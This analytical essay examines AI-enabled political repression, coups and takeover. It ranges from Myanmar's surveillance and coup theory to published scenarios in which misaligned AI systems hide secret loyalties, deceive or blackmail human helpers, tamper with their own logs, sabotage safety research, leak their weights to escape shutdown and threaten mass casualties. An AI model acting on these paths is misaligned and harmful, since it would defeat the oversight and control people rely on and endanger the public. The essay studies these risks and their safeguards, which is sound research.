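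The army has relied heavily on indiscriminate violence in the areas it does not hold. Data for Myanmar, a research group, had counted more than 100,000 burned homes by early 2025. A shortage of informants probably contributed, but the army also burned villages in earlier wars, and air strikes and arson are easier than controlling the ground, however good the army's intelligence is. The army also has informants in its own ranks, and the BBC interviewed soldiers who secretly passed information to the resistance. The resistance calls them "watermelons" because they are green outside and red inside. Monitoring the population's phones does little to stop them unless the army monitors its own officers as closely.

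Anyone planning to seize power would therefore need to protect the informants from the first day, in far more places than the ministries and broadcasters that a coup usually targets.

### The market for surveillance

Governments can buy monitoring systems instead of developing their own, as Myanmar's army did. The Geedge documents also list customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Pakistan. In a 2023 study of trade in facial recognition, Beraja and three colleagues found that dictatorships and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) considers the ability to suppress any protest the main danger of AI in such countries.

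Sales do not show that the systems work as promised or that buyers have no other suppliers. A 2025 Associated Press investigation showed that Chinese police themselves built much of their early surveillance with American hardware and software. If a system needs regular updates or sends data back to the exporting country, that country's government could also gain influence over the buyer.

### Why the reported cases are not typical

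Police have reasons to hide their most successful uses of AI. If they quietly warn an organiser and the protest never happens, there may be no arrest or court case for a journalist to notice. Glukhin's case became public because he was willing to sue and could take his case to an international court. Russia left that court's jurisdiction in September 2022, so a Russian arrested in the same way today could not bring a case there.

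Vendors exaggerate the accuracy of facial recognition. Innefu Labs, which supplies Delhi's police, advertised an accuracy of 99.7 percent in 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center. The police had told a court in 2018 that their system was 2 percent accurate. The two figures probably measure different things, since the police were trying to find missing children and a company can test its product on clear photographs. Police may repeat such claims to justify buying the systems, or because people who believe the cameras work are easier to deter.

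Campaigners and journalists look for abuses, so they report wrongful arrests but rarely write about a camera that never matched anyone. When an officer sees a false match, looks at the person and walks away, there is no record of the error. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English, which favours controversial systems and those that journalists have already investigated. Reported errors therefore cannot be used to calculate an error rate, and the number of reports from a country partly reflects how safe it is to investigate there. India has a long list of documented problems partly because of its courts, its newspapers and its law on access to official information.

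The Indian cases could still produce better evidence. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that A. A. Rahim, a member of parliament, has asked the Supreme Court to make the authorities disclose the technologies, databases and companies involved. His petition (published by LiveLaw, 2026) also cites a government think tank's warnings about bias and the lack of any way to complain. To find out how often the system erred, the court would also need to ask how many of the 2,873 matches an officer checked and how many identified the wrong person.

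## Scenarios in which a human faction seizes and holds power

Most of the governments in the case reports already held power when they began using AI against their opponents. Nobody has yet used advanced AI to take over a country, so researchers write scenarios. These can reveal the weak steps in a plan, but not how likely the plan is to succeed.

Probability estimates for these scenarios are rough, as Tom Davidson, who helped write the most detailed set of them, has shown. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent and called the figure "very made up". It reflects little beyond how worried he is. He reasoned that two of the steps might each have a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent for both. Giving each step 20 percent would produce 4 percent, and giving each 60 percent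 would produce 36. He then wondered whether to add the chances of a coup by a president and a coup by a company, which would raise the total again.

### Coups with few human supporters

*AI-enabled coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in April 2025, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Such AI was far beyond the systems of the time. A coup has always needed many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot, and the paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

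A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. In one scenario, a head of state in a confrontation with a rival power insists that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. Years later, the army might buy systems that pass every test but still obey the company's head.

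A few people could also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before release, and if progress sped up, a few months' lead could become an enormous advantage in capability. The people with access could use the AI to outmanoeuvre their opponents, hack the army's robots or design weapons for automated factories to build in secret.

Finding hidden opponents plays only a small part in these scenarios. Surveillance appears mainly where a head of state gradually dismantles the checks on their power, and even there it is one tool among several. We need to look at how coups succeed or fail to see what better identification of opponents would add.

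### Joining the side that will win

In *Seizing Power*, Singh studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He concludes that a coup is mainly a coordination problem among officers. Each wants to be on the winning side, and hardly any want a civil war, so they watch one another and join whichever side they expect the rest to join.

An officer's own politics may have little effect on whether they join a coup, as an invented example shows. Suppose an officer loses 10 by ending up on the losing side, and likes the government enough to gain 2 from backing it, whoever wins. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, the officer's expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from joining and 10*p* − 2 from staying loyal, so the officer joins once *p* is above 0.6. Somebody with no preference would join at 0.5, so liking the government makes only a modest difference. A convincing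 broadcast could easily make a bigger one by raising the officer's estimate of *p* from 0.1 to 0.7.

Coup plotters seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. Some gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an army might succeed in this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because officers who oppose a coup cannot safely find out how many others oppose it.

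The same logic can defeat a coup. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters then doubted that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this account but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In the example above, an officer who valued loyalty at 10 would never join the coup. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived, so the plotters' claims of wide support lost credibility once people learned that he had survived. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station and broadcast their victory,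 as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

### Whom better identification helps

Plotters might use AI to decide whom to recruit and whom to detain, and mistakes in recruiting are much more dangerous for them. Suppose they approach 20 officers who, software predicts, will not report them. If each prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that nobody reports the plot is only 12 percent. At 99 percent, it rises to 82 percent. But detaining an officer who would have stayed neutral does them very little harm. A mediocre system might therefore be good enough for a detention list, but would probably get plotters caught if they used it to recruit.

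Even perfect knowledge of an officer's political views would not be enough to predict what that officer will do. If Singh is right, the plotters also need to know what each officer expects the others to do, and those expectations can change within an hour. Most of the people the plotters would want to detain first are already known to them. The Turkish rebels, for example, needed to find the president and reach him before he could speak. AI is much better at tracking a known person like this than at judging loyalty.

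The incumbent has a harder search, but needs to find very few people. If 20 of 20,000 officers were plotting, a system that catches 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 18 plotters and about 200 innocent officers. Most of those flagged would be innocent, but a counterintelligence service could investigate all 218, and one confession might expose the other plotters. Even if the system had only a 20 percent chance of spotting each plotter, it would have about a 99 percent chance of spotting at least one, assuming that its misses were independent.

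With only three plotters, the chance of exposure falls to 49 percent. AI could therefore protect a conspiracy by reducing the number of people it needs. If AI did the work of 17 accomplices, that would help the remaining three more than a good list of loyal officers would.

Better identification should favour the incumbent as long as a plot needs many people and the plotters have no access to the government's data. If the plotters run the surveillance, better identification helps them instead. A security chief who joins the plot can track loyal commanders without arousing suspicion and keep fellow plotters off the list of suspects. This is riskier if other agencies can see who searched for whom.

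An elected president who wants to remove the limits on the office is in the strongest position. Such a president can claim legal authority at each step and, as Davidson points out, has no secret loyalty for anyone to discover. The judges, legislators and election officials who stand in the way are public figures, so the president doesn't have to work out who they are. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full, and *AI-enabled coups* warns that cheap AI labour would let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. Software could search a judge's tax returns for a prosecutable mistake and leave the president's allies alone.

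The head of an AI company would start with the best models but would have to hide the plan from employees, auditors and the government. Somebody might invent a test that exposes a secretly loyal model after it has sat in storage for five years. The military's equipment would probably run on hundreds of different AI systems, and Davidson thinks it might be too hard to keep hidden control over all of them. But he thinks it would be enough if 10 percent were secretly loyal and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

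A company head might also worry that a model that can hide one loyalty is hiding another. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of this would deter somebody with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy such a model widely had already accepted most of that risk.

Better information might affect how often people attempt coups more than how often the attempts succeed. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of being executed. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and it stays near half even when attempts become rare. On this view, a government that got better at catching plotters would face fewer coup attempts, but each would be about as likely to succeed as before.

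### The cost of staying in power

Once in office, the faction has to keep finding and stopping new opponents. AI would cut some of the costs of doing so much more than others:

| Cost | Without AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | Many people, who may lie or report nothing | Lower, except for infiltrating groups that meet in person |
| Analysts | Large staffs to read reports and compare files | Much lower |
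| Enforcers | Police and soldiers, who need pay and may refuse | Similar until machines can do the physical work, then much lower |
| Arrest and detention | Courts, prisons, guards and angry relatives | Cheaper paperwork, but prisons and relatives remain |
| Welfare | Benefits for everyone, because opponents are hidden | Lower if the ruler can pick out likely organisers |
| Elite rivalry | Shared spoils and divided security services | Fewer rivals, each controlling more |
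| Economic loss | Strikes, emigration and poor decisions | Similar as long as people do most of the work |
| Succession | A possible power struggle at each handover | Uncertain |

AI could already do much of the analysts' work. The Stasi's informants kept their ordinary jobs, so replacing them would probably have saved less money than replacing the officers who met them and read their reports.

Even if AI made it cheaper to identify opponents, a regime would still have to pay most of its security costs. Suppose it spends 30 percent of its security budget on informants and analysts and 70 percent on police, soldiers and prisons. If AI cuts the cost of informants and analysts by 90 percent, the whole budget falls by 27 percent. If machines also halve the cost of police, soldiers and prisons, the total reduction is 62 percent. These shares are invented, but for any regime that spends more on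 force than on information, the larger potential saving is in replacing enforcers.

How soon that could happen depends on robots. *AI-enabled coups* cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Running 100,000 robots around the clock would cost roughly $16 billion a year now, and less than $0.9 billion if the hourly cost fell that far. The estimate covers only cost, and the paper notes that robots need significant progress before they can match people at every task. A robot may be able to guard a door but not search a block of flats.

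Machines would also ease the agency problem, since a robot has no family in the crowd and no reason to desert when the ruler looks weak. This could matter more to the ruler than the money saved.

The rest of society can also make a country ungovernable. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back to civilians after widespread dissatisfaction. A ruler whose economy ran on AI might not have to give way, and would have less reason to pay for schools and clinics. Until AI can replace workers in this way, a ruler who jails engineers and frightens investors damages the economy he depends on, however accurately the police choose their targets.

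Rivalry among the elite may be the hardest threat for a ruler to reduce. In his 2012 book on authoritarian rule, Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about one in nine. A system for finding dissidents among the public does little to protect a ruler from a defence minister. Using the system to monitor ministers as well could help, but whoever operated it would then become the main threat.

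*AI-enabled coups* suggests that a successful leader could later replace even close allies with AI. The allies can presumably foresee this. A general who helps deploy a robot army makes generals unnecessary, and the ruler cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Generals therefore have a reason to move against the ruler while human soldiers still follow their orders, and the risk of another coup could be highest just before the ruler becomes secure.

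### Could such rule last forever?

The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether totalitarian governments were short-lived by nature or by luck. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system, and that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war. He thinks a regime's longevity depends mainly on succession. Future leaders who see how people live in freer countries may lose faith in the system, but a regime that shuts out the rest of the world risks falling behind.

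Caplan therefore considers two things especially dangerous, namely any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork.

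AI might be the technology Caplan feared. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), Clare suggests that a regime could manage succession by encoding its ideology and aims in a persistent AI system, though he thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to come to dominate the world. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly, because people can copy software exactly, store it in many places and check the copies for errors. They think institutions built on such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years if strong enough to resist outside attack.

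Preserving a ruler's goals does not ensure that anyone will carry them out. A dead ruler's instructions could survive on a server while a nephew and a general fought for control of it. If the software could overrule both of them, it would in effect be the new ruler, and its actual goals might differ from the dead ruler's.

A dictatorship would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 percent to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. In the study of digital repression by Frantz and colleagues, just under 4 percent of dictatorships collapsed each year, nearly sixty times that rate. At a constant 4 percent, half would be gone in 17 years. More digital repression was associated with a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, and if it caused that difference, half would still be gone in about 25 years. No recorded effect of digital surveillance comes close to the reduction needed.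 The case for permanent rule therefore has to rest on AI that replaces enforcers and successors, for which there is no record.

Identifying opponents also does not defeat them, as the Stasi found when crowds filled the streets in 1989. This is a strong objection to the idea that identification alone could make a regime permanent. The objection is weaker if the ruler has machines that would clear the streets on command, though such a ruler might still need the protesters' labor.

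Slow institutions might prevent a ruler from replacing soldiers with robots. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do. They do not discuss coups, but their argument seems to apply. An army would have to test its robots, retrain its officers and rewrite its procedures before it could do without soldiers, which would give courts and legislatures time to object. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

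That protection is incomplete. War or the fear of it can hurry an army into buying weapons before testing them properly, as in Davidson's scenarios. A company with its own automated factories would not have to wait for a ministry to change its procedures. A president can also dismiss officials who are delaying adoption. Institutions that adopt AI slowly may also be slow to adopt rules against its misuse.

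### Safeguards and the steps they would block

*AI-enabled coups* proposes safeguards against each of its paths to power:

| Safeguard | Step it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups | Replacing people who might refuse with machines that won't | The law may be unclear, or the ruler may change it |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Hidden control of systems that others rely on | Auditors need deep access and strong AI of their own |
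| Share access to the strongest AI | One group's advantage over everyone else | Some capabilities are dangerous to share |
| Divide command of military AI and use several suppliers | One person's control of enough force | Suppliers may all build on the same model |
| Use AI to secure critical systems before deploying it widely | Hacking the army's robots | Finding flaws to fix looks like finding flaws to exploit |
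| Supervise weapons research and factories | Secretly building a private army | Civilian factories may be easy to convert |
| Forbid partisan use of government AI | Political surveillance and selective prosecution | The government may have to police itself |

Audits would work best with at least two independent developers. Davidson suggests that each company's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties, or that one company's system could control a military robot and the other's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems. A single national AI project would remove this check, although it might make models harder for foreign spies to steal. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could still be safer than the lightly regulated companies of 2025, and that several well-regulated projects would be safer than either.

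It is harder to decide what military AI designed to obey the law should do when people disagree about the law. If it followed a court's rulings, the judges could stage a coup. *AI-enabled coups* tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. But a military that stayed out of every domestic dispute would not stop a smaller armed group, so a faction with 10 percent of the military's systems could win while the rest stood by.

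Filan raised the opposite worry, that machines could enforce the law too well. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and an army of perfectly law-abiding robots would presumably have put it down. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. He said that once a government automates its army, it has already built in some answer to whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis.

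Refusals also have limits, because in tests models often help with routine programming on repressive software. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that developers keep logs and review them for suspicious patterns across many sessions. It also proposes that AI systems alert independent overseers when somebody asks for help with a coup. This would make the systems informants against plotters, and a government that could redefine "coup" might use them against its critics.

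Most of these safeguards would do little to stop a government from identifying its opponents. A government could buy models with no hidden loyalties, share them with every party and obey every law, and still use them to find critics to prosecute for real tax offences. Only the ban on partisan use addresses this directly, and the report's safeguards are meant for democracies, where someone outside the government might enforce such a ban. Davidson told AXRP that in China and Russia, where the ruler has already completed much of the process, preventing it sometimes feels "a bit hopeless".

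A determined leader could also remove many of the safeguards. The report expresses hope that they would still deter opportunists, who might seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling obstacles. It also argues that a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own. But as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, a government can punish the supplier and turn to a competitor, so a contractual limit on surveillance holds only if every supplier good enough for the job insists on it.

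## Scenarios in which a misaligned AI system seizes and holds power

Few writers have asked whether a misaligned AI system that seized power would target individual opponents. Writers on AI takeover mostly ask whether such a system could defeat people at all, and theories of selective repression concern human rulers and armed groups. Published scenarios describe possible paths to power, but any conclusion about selective repression along the way is an inference from theories about people, and there are no real cases to check it against.

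### How the scenarios describe the path to power

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems no smarter than skilled humans could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies would work together against humanity.

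People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would need at least one base safe from shutdown. Human helpers could rent the servers and buy the land, which would make the base look like ordinary private property. The system might recruit these helpers by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well once it was in charge. It might also fake a company's records so that the company's servers seemed to be doing their normal work.

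Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes six steps that lead from building capable systems to a permanent catastrophe. He multiplied his probabilities for the steps to estimate about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Like Davidson's figure for coups, these estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement.

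AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has two endings, one of which leaves humans in control. In the other, a misaligned system called Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the developer's. Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving excellent advice, lobbying and trading favours. It considers an open coup too risky while people can still shut it down. Humans build its factories for very high pay until robots can replace them. In 2030, Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its expansion.

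In these scenarios, as in those about human coups, AI does work that once required many people's consent. Davidson thinks the two threats have a similar structure, and that many of the same safeguards, such as audits for hidden loyalties, would help against both. *AI-enabled coups* warns that if a leader unwittingly used a misaligned system to take power, the leader might hold it only until the system took over for itself.

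### Who could report the system

At the start, the AI system is the hidden opponent, and its developers can inspect it, retrain it or switch it off.

Kalyvas's theory fits this stage poorly. Kalyvas (2006), in *Concepts*, defines civil war as armed combat within a sovereign entity between parties that were under a common authority when the fighting began. He thinks war shapes people's choices radically differently from peace, even violent peace. A system hiding on a company's servers is closer to a conspirator in peacetime than to a guerrilla army. The theory becomes more useful if the system gains control of places that its opponents cannot easily enter.

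Researchers, auditors and other AI systems could all report a misaligned AI system. In AI 2027, an older model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4, the misaligned system, improves its work on some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging that research. Researchers write a memo about this and other warning signs, and somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

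The researchers identify the right opponent, but the people in charge do not act. Kalyvas expects a group in full control to ignore denunciations because it believes there are hardly any real defectors. The committee behaves similarly, but it has less control than it thinks.

In Kalyvas's account, people denounce someone only when the gain outweighs the expected harm from retaliation. This suggests that reporting a misaligned AI system would become more dangerous over time. A weak system can hardly retaliate, so a researcher mainly has to fear the employer. Agent-4, however, also runs the company's cybersecurity, and a system in that position might see a complaint before any human acted on it. Reporting may therefore be safest early on, when there is the least evidence against the system.

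Some models have reported wrongdoing in tests without being asked to, but an AI informant might also change sides. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a sequel to AI 2027, includes examples of both. In this scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4, which has already tampered with its own logs, draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. This response, which resembles what Kalyvas calls counterdenunciation, leaves the human experts unsure. The president orders the company to shut Agent-4 down anyway. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with China's leading model, which is also misaligned.

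### What evaluators concluded about current models

Developers now publish their own assessments of this danger. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support "very low". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report models three catastrophic threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

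The research group METR, which independently reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report, has also run a pilot assessment of the problem in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company would run outside its control.

### Paying, deceiving and threatening helpers

The government would see anyone who knowingly helped a misaligned system as a defector. In Kalyvas's model, people defect only if the likely gain outweighs the likely punishment. If prison would be ten times as bad for a helper as the payment would be good, the helper should agree only if the chance of getting caught is below one in eleven. A system with no territory could do little to protect its helpers, so paid accomplices might be expensive and unreliable.

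A misaligned AI system could avoid much of the risk of being reported by deceiving its helpers, because people who think they work for an ordinary company see no reason to go to the police. Suppose the system needs 30 helpers. If all of them know the truth and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 21 percent. If only three know, and each of the other 27 has a 1 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance that nobody does rises to 65 percent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the helpers as acting independently, but it illustrates why a system might prefer helpers who don't know the truth.

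Threats would be less reliable at first. A blackmailed official could report the threat, and the developers might switch the system off before it released the material. The threat would be more convincing if copies of the system were running somewhere else. Such a base would let the system protect its helpers and punish informants, much as control of a village does for an armed group, but the system would need helpers to get the base.

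In the sequel to AI 2027, Agent-4 gets around this by offering itself to governments. It leaks its weights (the files needed to run it) and tells leaders in several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it. These countries have their own courts and armies, so their officials have much less to fear from Washington if they work with Agent-4.

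### How it differs from a human faction

A misaligned system would have some large advantages over human plotters, but it would start with no lawful authority and no force. Apart from what the scenarios describe, this comparison is an inference:

| | Human faction using AI | Misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People who must know the plan | A few | Possibly none, though it may need many unwitting helpers |
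| Loyalty | Members may confess or change sides | Copies probably share the same goals, but a new model might not |
| Data | Whatever the members' posts let them see | Whatever its users and developers connect it to |
| Legitimacy | Can claim an office or an emergency | Needs a human front, or leaders who follow its advice |
| Physical force | Perhaps some police or soldiers | None until it controls robots, weapons or obedient people |

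Because copies of an AI system would share goals, testing several of them would help less than investigating several human plotters. Investigators with a 20 percent chance of spotting each of 20 human plotters would probably catch at least one. But 20 identical copies might all pass or all fail the same test, so the chance of catching any could remain 20 percent. Developers could improve their chances by varying the tests, and if they caught one copy, they could withdraw them all.

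Loyalty between generations of AI systems is less certain. In AI 2027, Agent-4 has to work out how to align Agent-5 to itself before trusting it. A company head who wanted to pass a secret loyalty on from one model to the next would have to solve the same problem.

A trusted system might also easily identify its opponents. In AI 2027, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and its critics put their worries in memos. Few dictators have had such candid information about their subjects. But a system that still depended on people's trust could not openly punish anyone. It might quietly blackmail an official, as Agent-5 perhaps does, or ruin a critic's reputation, as the Stasi did. Such measures remove individuals without warning others, so they lack the deterrent effect that makes selective violence useful in Kalyvas's theory. The system could deter others this way only once it no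 longer needed to hide.

### If the ruler no longer needs the population

A misaligned AI system with its own machines might have little reason to repress people selectively. Kalyvas's theory covers only groups that want people's obedience. Rulers normally need obedience because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, but such a system might need none of this.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and it cannot treat them or their families too badly. If AI does most of the work, a government can fund itself with taxes from AI companies and use machines as police. This can happen without any AI system plotting a takeover, because governments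 and companies that kept relying on people would lose out to those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison supports the claim that such governments become less responsive, but not the claim that they start killing people at random. Oil states still need human guards and officials, and many spend heavily on their citizens.

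An invented example shows what could change. A district of 10,000 people contains 10 opponents. The ruler can find and detain those 10, or spend 100,000 on expelling everyone and lose whatever the residents contribute beyond their upkeep:

| Net contribution per resident | Cost of finding and detaining 10 opponents | Net cost of expelling everyone | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10.1 million | Selective |
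| 50 | 1 million | 600,000 | Indiscriminate |
| 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Selective |
| −20 | 50,000 | A gain of 100,000 | Indiscriminate |

Expelling residents is very expensive when they contribute a lot, but it becomes cheaper than a million-unit search once they contribute less than 90 each. AI might also make the search much cheaper. In the third row, AI has cut the cost of the search to 50,000, and the ruler does better with selective repression even though the residents contribute nothing.

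The last row is the most dangerous case, because people use land and energy that the ruler would rather use for something else. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could outcompete people for such resources. In AI 2027, people die because they are an obstacle, whether or not they have resisted, and a ruler that wants everyone gone has no reason to identify opponents.

The example leaves out two other drawbacks of indiscriminate harm. Human soldiers may refuse to carry it out, and survivors may join a rival. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove the risk of refusal, but the risk of defection depends on whether a rival exists. A human dictator might also keep people alive for reasons unrelated to their work, such as family ties or a wish for admirers, which a misaligned system might not have.

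### How long dependence might last

The transition could take years, during which a ruler would still have reasons to be selective. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of US economic output goes to workers' pay, so a ruler who harmed workers at random today would lose a great deal. Even in the very fast AI 2027 scenario, human workers are still building factories in 2028.

The system in that scenario relies mostly on co-optation during these years. The politicians Agent-5 advises are generous to people who lose their jobs, and later almost everyone receives a luxurious basic income. In Xu's theory, a ruler who cannot identify the radicals gives benefits to everyone, which is costly. If machines produced enormous wealth, a system could afford to buy off the whole population, and might have little need for selective repression even while it depended on people.

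Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose their influence without resisting. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that speeds up this loss but none that slows it down, and underestimates organised resistance. He expects serious conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming. His historical comparisons show that societies have changed the course of earlier technologies, but not that they would succeed this time. If he is right about the timing, though, people would resist while strikes could still do economic damage and soldiers could still refuse orders.

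Rivals could also give a misaligned AI a reason to avoid indiscriminate harm. In the AI Futures Project's sequel, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, because the United States has more computing power and an aligned model. Human support is one of that model's main advantages. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would protect people if the AI systems on every side joined forces against them, as the American and Chinese systems do in AI 2027.

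A rival also protects civilians less if it has no use for them. Villagers who flee a massacre can give guerrillas food, recruits and information, but they might add little to an army of machines. Refugees could still be useful if they knew where the servers were or could cut the power.

An AI can gain more by threatening people if its rival cares about them. In the sequel, Agent-4 and its ally would probably lose an all-out war, but they have weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Elara-3 wants to prevent those deaths, so it agrees to let the pair have three-quarters of the resources of outer space. Because they threaten everyone, they don't need to identify their opponents.
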